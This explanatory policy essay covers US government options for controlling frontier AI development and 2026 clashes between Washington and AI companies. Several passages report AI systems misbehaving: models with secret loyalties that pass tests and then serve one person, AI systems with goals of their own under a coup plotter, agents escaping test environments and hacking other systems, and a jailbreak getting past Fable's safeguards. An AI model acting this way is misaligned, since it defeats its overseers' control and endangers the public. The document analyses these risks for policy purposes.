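Genesis is a programme for using AI in science. The order directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines its laboratories' supercomputers with government data, robotic laboratories and AI models for particular sciences. The platform is meant to use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. At the launch, the Department of Energy (2025) said the programme's goal was to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

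The order does not mention AGI. It treats companies as partners and does not merge them, take over their computers or limit what they train. It provides no money, and the work depends on what Congress appropriates. Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, wants Congress to spend more on research and write the programme into law, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

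The department's two rounds of awards so far come to about a 250th of what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today. It announced $320 million in December 2025 (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*) and another $159 million in October 2026 (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have contributed AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion, five times as much as the two rounds (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

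The programme is nevertheless under way. According to *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026), the department was deploying AI agents across its national laboratories by December 2026. Gil has also had to rebut reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

A later president could build on Genesis. The order calls for secure computers that can train large models, procedures for vetting users, and standard agreements with companies, all of which an AGI project would need. But the government would still lack the companies' best models, most of their chips, and the people who know how to use them.

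### The Manhattan Project and the German bomb

The Manhattan Project grew out of a fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and Germany had first-rate physicists and a supply of uranium. But the American effort began slowly. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, but Aschenbrenner recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for a $6,000 grant. For months in 1941, a US committee ignored a British report on the feasibility of a bomb. The full-scale effort began only that December. By Berg and Ho's figures, it cost 0.4 per cent of GDP at its peak, which would be about $122 billion a year today.

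Germany had meanwhile decided against a crash programme. In 1942 its officials judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the work shrank to modest reactor research. British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that no big German project existed. The Americans got convincing evidence that November, when the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies, found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb in prospect and had not yet built a working reactor.

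The United States continued the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first atomic test. The country was still at war with Japan and had already spent most of the project's $2 billion, and some officials were thinking about the advantage a bomb would give it over the Soviet Union. Most of the staff knew little about the intelligence on Germany's program. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up. Historians know of no other scientist there who resigned for that reason.

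A government-run AGI project could continue after its original justification had disappeared. Suppose the United States started one because it believed China was racing to superintelligence, and later learned that China was not. By then the project would have staff, contractors, half-built data centres and officials who had promised results. The people involved could find other reasons to finish, even though beating China was the reason for accepting a risk of losing control of the AI.

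### The missile gap

American leaders overestimated a rival again in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, US intelligence projected that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians called the expected Soviet lead the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four. The United States was well ahead, yet it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union responded with a large build-up.

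In the moratorium model, two states that would both prefer to pause end up racing because each misreads the other. The missile gap is a real case of that mistake, and it gives some support to doubts about whether China is racing to AGI. But intelligence agencies also underestimate their rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test took place less than two months after that estimate.

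Fears of a missile gap ended because satellites let the United States count Soviet missiles. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to train a superintelligence or to serve customers. A government considering an AGI project would therefore probably have to act on weaker evidence than Kennedy eventually had.

### How far a project could speed up AI

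Berg and Ho, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimate what a project might achieve if the government pooled the companies' computing power and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They assume ample money and political support and look mainly at physical limits, so their estimate is not a forecast.

At Apollo's peak, NASA received about 0.8 per cent of GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho suppose that a project spends this much for three years, that four-fifths of it goes on hardware, and that each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power every year. The chips could then perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in a 100-day training run. Adding up the chips that the United States is likely to have by then, equivalent to about 27 million of Nvidia's H100s, gives 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho settle on 2 ×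 10²⁹ by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 500 times that used for the largest model as of July 2025. They think a project could reach this scale roughly two years earlier than otherwise expected.

Electricity would be a smaller obstacle than chips. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. The biggest power plants have usually taken about five years to build, but companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The generating equipment might cost only about $8 billion, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first.

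Chips would be harder to get. A war over Taiwan could cut off much of the supply, and it is also one of the events most likely to make the US government want a project. Researchers would also need time to run the many smaller experiments that lead up to a very large training run.

The estimate also suggests that central control would matter more than public money. The $244 billion a year is close to what Berg and Ho already expected the United States to spend on AI hardware. Pooling the existing chips would multiply the largest developer's compute by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. A government could therefore get much of the acceleration by forcing developers to merge, without Apollo-scale spending.

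### Three designs

The most centralised design puts all frontier development into one project under direct government control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it is a good idea. The report describes a possible legal route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and gives the president some control over who receives essential materials and services. If the government took all the computing power that frontier training requires, nobody else could build frontier models, even if the companies remained private. Whether the Act allows this without the approval of Congress or the courts is in dispute.

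Under "soft nationalisation", several companies survive and the government gradually tightens its control over them. Officials might begin by requiring reports on new models, then put permanent inspectors inside the companies, vet their customers and require advance approval for large training runs. Later they could demand board seats or choose executives. The government has a similar relationship with weapons manufacturers. It rarely owns them, as Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, but it is their main customer, controls their security clearances, places its own staff in their factories and can make them fill its orders first. Soft nationalisation looks more likely than a takeover because some AI developers belong to companies worth trillions of dollars, and their AI work is hard to separate from the rest of the business. The government's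 orders to AI companies in 2026 were a step towards it.

Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the Armstrong model, proposes that AGI be developed privately, with shares open to investors worldwide. His open global investment model could have one AGI company or several. Foreign governments and their citizens could invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country, and some shares might carry far more votes than others. The host government would still regulate the company and could stop an unsafe product, but it would promise not to seize the company or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom considers the present arrangement a rough version of this model, since many AI companies and their suppliers already have outside shareholders.

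### Effects on the race

A single project would end the race between American companies, and in the Armstrong model fewer competitors usually lower the chance of disaster. If the American project had a comfortable lead over China, it could also take more precautions.

However, China might respond to a centralised US project by accelerating its own work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024) finds it unclear whether centralising would slow the race with China or speed it up, and adds that China might try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. China could also sabotage the project directly. A US government that had justified the project as necessary to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead. That would undo much of the safety that a lead brings in the model.

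Secrecy could make China's reaction worse. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) support a national programme but think the Manhattan Project is the wrong model. They argue that a secret military effort would provoke a race to build power plants and data centres, which China is very good at, and would make Americans distrust AI as they came to distrust nuclear power. They prefer a public, civilian programme like Apollo, which would spread AI through the economy and fund safety research, along with methods that companies neglect. Its openness might well reassure other countries, but Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union, so openness alone would not remove the pressure to be first.

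Under soft nationalisation, the companies would keep competing unless the government restrained them. It could do this by requiring the same precautions of every company, so that none fell behind its competitors by taking them. Although this requirement would not bind China, it also would not look like a crash programme.

Bostrom's model is meant to weaken a rival's motive for racing by giving the rival a share of the gains. In the moratorium model, a state is more willing to join its rival's pause when the winner's advantage is smaller. Bostrom acknowledges that shares would not currently persuade rivals to abandon their own projects, though they might make those projects less urgent.

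The difficulty is that Chinese investors would have to trust the United States to honour their shares when the shares were worth most and the United States was strongest. In Fearon's theory of war, Weakville cannot rely on Strongland's promises for the same reason. Shares also give a country money and votes, which offer little protection if the host government can use the AI for military purposes.

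### Theft and safety work

Protection against theft is one of the better arguments for a single project. Such a project would have fewer sites and staff to guard, and intelligence agencies could vet the researchers and watch the data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to keep well-resourced states from stealing model weights without government help. Several companies under state direction could get the same help, but if their models were about equally good, a thief would only need to break into the worst defended company.

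Centralising AGI development would not guarantee security. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union during the Manhattan Project. A single project would also give spies a more valuable target, and the Forethought essay warns that China might try harder to steal from it.

Security is a weak point of open global investment. Bostrom would let the host government vet technical staff, but he also suggests placing data centres in several countries to deter that government from seizing the company. The countries could hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries sent regular approval. These arrangements would protect investors, but they would also create more places to attack and could let foreign governments halt American AI.

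A single project has an advantage for safety work because it can stop development without losing to a domestic competitor. Whether it would stop depends on who is in charge and what they know. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes seven features for the project, most of which are meant to get bad news to people with the power to act on it.

The first is a reporting system in which technical teams would report at regular intervals, after every set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. Urgent warnings would follow the example of CRITIC, a US intelligence system that in its first year cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue for them.

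The project would also need rules for pausing. Both engineers and leaders could call an emergency halt, and at each formal checkpoint the project could continue only if its staff made a positive case that the next stage was safe. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block the training of new models or refuse to give existing ones wider permissions. Auditors would examine how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint.

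The other three features would prepare the project for later developments. One group would follow rivals' progress and plan responses to a theft, an attack or an attempted power grab. Another would develop ways to check compliance with a future treaty, perhaps through controls built into chips. A plan for automated research would limit the authority given to AI systems as they took over the work.

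These proposals address the way the Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had ended. Staff would have regular occasions to ask whether the reason for hurrying still held, and leaders would have to stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly. But the board would be useful only if its members could say no to a president. If the president could dismiss them at will, or withhold reports from them by citing secrecy, the checkpoints might have no effect.

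The other designs are less centralised and allow more outside criticism. Independent companies can check one another's work, and researchers who leave one can join another. However, a company that pauses may lose its customers to a less careful one, and Bostrom accepts that this could be a reason to have a single AGI company under his model. He also expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI advances very fast. Government experts might then have to work inside the company, which would make regulation harder to distinguish from nationalisation.

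### Checks on power

Secrecy kept the Manhattan Project outside democratic control. Only a few leaders in Congress knew it existed, and Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death made him president. Aschenbrenner wants to avoid repeating this and suggests that the Senate confirm a future project's main officials. He still trusts government more than companies. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept the armed forces in check, while the special boards meant to govern AI companies failed when first tested.

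Bostrom thinks power would be safer if it were divided between the government and a private company, because the company can resist the government and the government can regulate the company. He also argues that a national project would be less representative than it sounds. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so even if they all shared control equally, nearly 96 per cent of people would have none. That gives a Gini coefficient of 0.96, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything. Worldwide ownership of company shares scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal. The comparison assumes that owning shares and having a vote are much the same thing, which people with no savings would probably dispute.

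Forethought tentatively opposes a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power. No other Western project could compete with it, the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, and the developer would be closer to the government. Aschenbrenner can reply that the US government already has enough force to seize control of the country and has not done so. But that has depended on people who could refuse orders, and advanced AI could replace many of them.

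### How AI could help a few people seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could take power without the cooperation of many others. The group might be a head of government and a few aides, military officers, or the leaders of an AI company. It could act suddenly, as in a traditional coup, or an elected leader could remove the checks on their power one by one.

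In the most straightforward case, leaders replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. A president might order drones, robots and automated offices to put the president's instructions above everything else, including the law.

A model's loyalty could also be secret. Someone with access to its training might teach it to behave normally until a certain moment and then serve one person. The model could pass its tests, and the armed forces could adopt it widely with no reason to suspect it. AI systems already help build their successors, so a model with a hidden loyalty might pass that loyalty on to them.

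Finally, a small group might keep the best AI for itself. If a project's AI could do the work of a million experts in hacking, weapons design and political strategy, while everyone outside had a much weaker model, the project's leaders could plan a takeover without recruiting anyone who might report them. Their opponents might not understand what was happening until it was too late.

A centralised project would make all three routes easier. If one family of models supplied the whole government, a single hidden loyalty could affect every part of it. The project's lead over other developers would give its leaders abilities no one else had, and secrecy would keep outsiders from noticing.

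Several safeguards address these routes. Developers can train models to refuse to help anyone seize power unlawfully, and can publish the rules their models follow. Auditors can look for hidden loyalties in the models and their training data, and strict security can prevent even senior staff from altering a model alone. Government bodies can limit their own use of AI by law, and the armed forces can buy from several suppliers. Giving Congress, the courts and independent experts access to very capable AI would help them notice and oppose a plot.

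One objection to the argument is that, until robots can replace most soldiers, a plotter will need some human help to occupy a parliament by force. This makes a sudden military coup less likely in the near term, but it gives less protection against an elected leader who uses AI for surveillance and propaganda and to staff a compliant civil service.

Another objection is that exclusive access may not last. Abiri's figures show Chinese models quickly catching up with American ones, and if several companies have similar systems, a plotter will face opponents who are nearly as well equipped. This objection is reasonable while developers compete, but it would be much weaker after a merger, at least inside the United States.

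The safeguards also conflict with other aims. Every extra body with access to a powerful model is another place spies might steal it from. A model that refuses unlawful orders has to judge what is lawful, perhaps during a constitutional crisis when judges disagree. If it judges badly, its overseers may have trouble correcting it, because it has learned that orders from above are sometimes illegitimate.

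A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the risks of a human coup and an AI takeover are linked, so work on one can also help with the other. Someone attempting a coup with AI would have to trust the systems with real power and could not easily use other people to watch over them. If those systems had goals of their own, the plotter would have removed many of the people who could have stopped them.

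## How the US government gained a hold over frontier AI companies in 2026

In 2026, US government officials delayed two companies' frontier models, helped decide who could use them first, and punished a developer that refused the Pentagon's terms. They relied mostly on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as keeping saboteurs out of military computers, and on requests that companies found hard to refuse. The outcome looks a lot like the early stages of soft nationalisation, although the government did not take over any AI company.

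### The Pentagon's terms for Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and much intelligence work but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these contractual limits technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model, according to undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

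In autumn 2025, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction on their use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary), met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

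Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work.

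The formal designations followed in early March under two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let the Pentagon exclude suppliers that might expose its systems to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

### The court rulings

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation and the federal ban in March, as CBS News reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond first. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to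 support.

By then government lawyers had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic kept a back door into models the Pentagon was using. They conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. They now argued only that they could not trust the company, mainly because it had publicly criticised the Pentagon. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, and that officials were discussing sensitive uses of its newer Mythos model while defending the designation in court.

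The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge under the 2018 Act and on 8 April declined to suspend that designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

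The second ruling does not overturn the first because the cases involve different laws. Lin rejected the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors work on. The courts disagree more about what makes a supplier risky. At the hearing in May, Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every frontier model. If unpredictability and distrust are enough to make a supplier risky, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI company it has a dispute with.

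In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

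The Pentagon's concern about supplier control is reasonable, but it is mainly a reason to choose another supplier and does not explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for unrelated work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system. A commander would not want a disagreement about contract terms in the middle of an operation. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to change suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change.

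### Executive Order 14409

By spring the administration had a second concern about Anthropic. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities and could work out how to exploit them. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

Under the order, national security agencies must develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. An earlier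 draft allowed up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The order says that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models. It also presents the scheme as an alternative to burdensome regulation, which the administration says would stifle American innovation. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order relies on no statute that would support a compulsory system, so it could hardly have created one.

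The scheme's coverage is narrow because the benchmark measures cyber ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could also miss dangers if major developers stay out or the review is too short. It describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, towards security against cyberattacks and other external threats.

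The order also does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long the early-access stage can last. The 30 days end when partners receive the model, even if the public still has no access. Just Security therefore warns that the government and a few favoured companies could keep a model to themselves indefinitely.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to suspend access by foreign nationals.

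US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if that person is in the United States. The directive therefore applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called the directive the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

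The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that all the models the company tested could write the same code. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US government cannot withdraw. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government's case is hard to assess because its letter gave no details of its concern.

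Officials also gave a broader reason. The model had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their defences, perhaps within weeks, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official told Axios that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration also feared military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse such models. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. If a much better hacking tool were about to spread, a few weeks to repair government systems would be useful, whatever the merits of the Amazon report.

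According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

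Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, although it refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 publicly, but at the administration's request it introduced the model on 26 June to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

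The government issued no export-control directive in the OpenAI case and apparently did not need one. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the episode as evidence that the administration had an industry-wide policy and was not simply singling out Anthropic.

The voluntary framework that the June order called for was ready in early August, but the administration kept it secret, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures at about the same time, after AI models had broken out of their developers' control, and that lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" approach.

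The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, so a ban on sharing would remove one of the few expert safety checks outside both the company and the US government.

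### From the September accord to the NSA's request

On 29 September the White House announced an accord with the AI industry and the order that renamed AI "super intelligence". According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

In October Emil Michael threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Michael had negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon and now also sat on the president's "super intelligence" task force. After June, his threat was credible, and it made cooperation under the framework look much less voluntary.

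Early in December the government tried to influence the companies' research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and leave any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced new safeguards and restrictions on access to the findings, but no pause.

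The NSA made a request and, according to published accounts, cited no power to enforce it. A legal ban on publishing would be hard to defend in court, because the First Amendment rarely lets the government block speech in advance. The agency had good reason to worry, since cryptography protects banks, military communications and the weights of AI models. But the NSA also breaks codes, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it wants to repair a weakness or keep it for its own use. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies.

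### Is it a licensing system?

For 18 days in June, exporting Fable 5 required a licence. Lutnick withdrew the requirement in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CyberScoop. A licensing agency would describe its work in the same way, although four weeks earlier the president had signed an order disclaiming any licensing system.

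The order itself gives developers reasons to take part. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that the benchmark is classified, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The government also helps decide which organisations get early access, which gives companies a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it. Reddy acknowledges that a developer could decline to take part, which would make the framework irrelevant, but thinks this is unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

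Anthropic had further reasons to settle. Bove notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not have welcomed the risk that the US government might turn off its main product at any time.

This arrangement still differs greatly from ordinary licensing. A drug company knows what evidence it must submit before selling a new medicine and can challenge a refusal, whereas an AI company has no published test to pass and no deadline for officials to decide. There is also no public evidence that officials review every frontier model. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

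The government can stop a large American developer from releasing a model, so "licensing in practice" is a fair description of its power, but the process is less orderly than that suggests. The administration has something closer to a veto, which it can use when it notices a model it doesn't like. Developers who can't predict when it will do so have to keep officials happy in general.

### What early testing can prevent

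Supporters of AI safety rules have long wanted governments to be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) protested against the June directive but still called for a power to block unsafe models, through a transparent and fair process set out in law by Congress. Such a power would also let the government impose the same wait on every American company, so that none would be at a disadvantage for being cautious.

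The June directive treated companies unequally. Anthropic lost its best models while OpenAI could still sell GPT-5.5, although the later delay of GPT-5.6 partly offset this difference. Unequal treatment can make a race worse, because a company that has just been held back will rush to recover.

Up to 30 days of government access would also improve on the short external tests that Brundage described. Government testers may know about secret vulnerabilities and foreign hacking methods that private testers do not. Keeping their benchmark secret is also defensible, since publishing it could reveal which weaknesses worry the government most and let developers train their models to pass.

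But more testing would not necessarily have avoided the June crisis. The US government had already helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Officials then withdrew the model because of a report from Amazon. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's AI testers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Either the testers missed something important or the decision-makers gave their work little weight. Saif Khan, a technology adviser to the Biden administration, blamed a failure to prepare and to hire experts, and called the result an "almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS.

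The scheme offers much less protection against loss of control. It focuses on models that companies are about to release, but a developer may use a new system internally for months before that, and the system could escape from the developer's computers during that time. After the summer's containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called for mandatory incident reports, government investigations of serious cases, and more information about how companies use models internally. The public parts of the US framework require none of these.

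Government access also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could attract malicious actors. The risk is greatest if officials receive the model weights, and the June order does not specify whether they will.

Another worry, raised by RANE, is that restricting American models could slow innovation and give Chinese companies an advantage at home and abroad. The delays so far were too short to have much of that effect. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval of a broad release. The damage to trust abroad may last longer. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's control as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. Independent European programmes would add more developers to the AI race.

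### Secrecy, retaliation and military limits

An administration that can delay a product worth billions can ask for almost anything in return for not delaying it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials might begin with reasonable safety conditions and move on to controlling what models say. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the Democratic Party. The Center has no evidence that anyone has done this, but because the framework is unpublished, outsiders might not find out if someone did.

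The administration's earlier treatment of Anthropic makes these warnings harder to dismiss. When Commerce withdrew Fable, the Pentagon was already in court defending its designation of the company. Transformer could not tell whether officials were concerned about safety or trying to hurt a company they disliked. A government with a good reason to stop a release would face the same suspicion, and other developers might then be slower to report dangerous results to it.

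If the government became a shareholder in OpenAI, as the company has discussed, officials would also be deciding when OpenAI's competitors could sell their products. With secret criteria, those competitors could not check whether officials were judging every model honestly.

The pressure over military use is more directly relevant to the danger of AI-enabled coups, which mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would both make easier. Anthropic tried to keep its model from being used for either, and the government responded with a ban. The next day OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for classified Pentagon systems. This showed other companies that they can lose a great deal of business by setting such limits.

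Anthropic's two limits were never a strong barrier, because the company could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed them. One can also fairly object to a private company deciding how an elected government defends the country, and Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. Congress could settle the matter by prohibiting particular uses. Until it does, "all lawful uses" means that current law sets the limits, and Anthropic thought current law was inadequate on domestic surveillance.

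Judging by the events of 2026, government control probably reduces the chance that a very capable hacking model reaches the public before anyone has prepared for it. It does little about accidents inside the companies, and it gives a small group of officials more influence over who has the best AI and what they may do with it. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely one thinks those officials are to abuse that influence.

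### Rules in Europe and proposals in Congress

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). The EU's AI Act grants these powers, and companies can read it before they release a model.

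On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the EU AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, neither the Act nor the American framework would cover some of the most dangerous work that happens before a release. Europe also cannot stop an American company from developing a model, though it can make the model less profitable.

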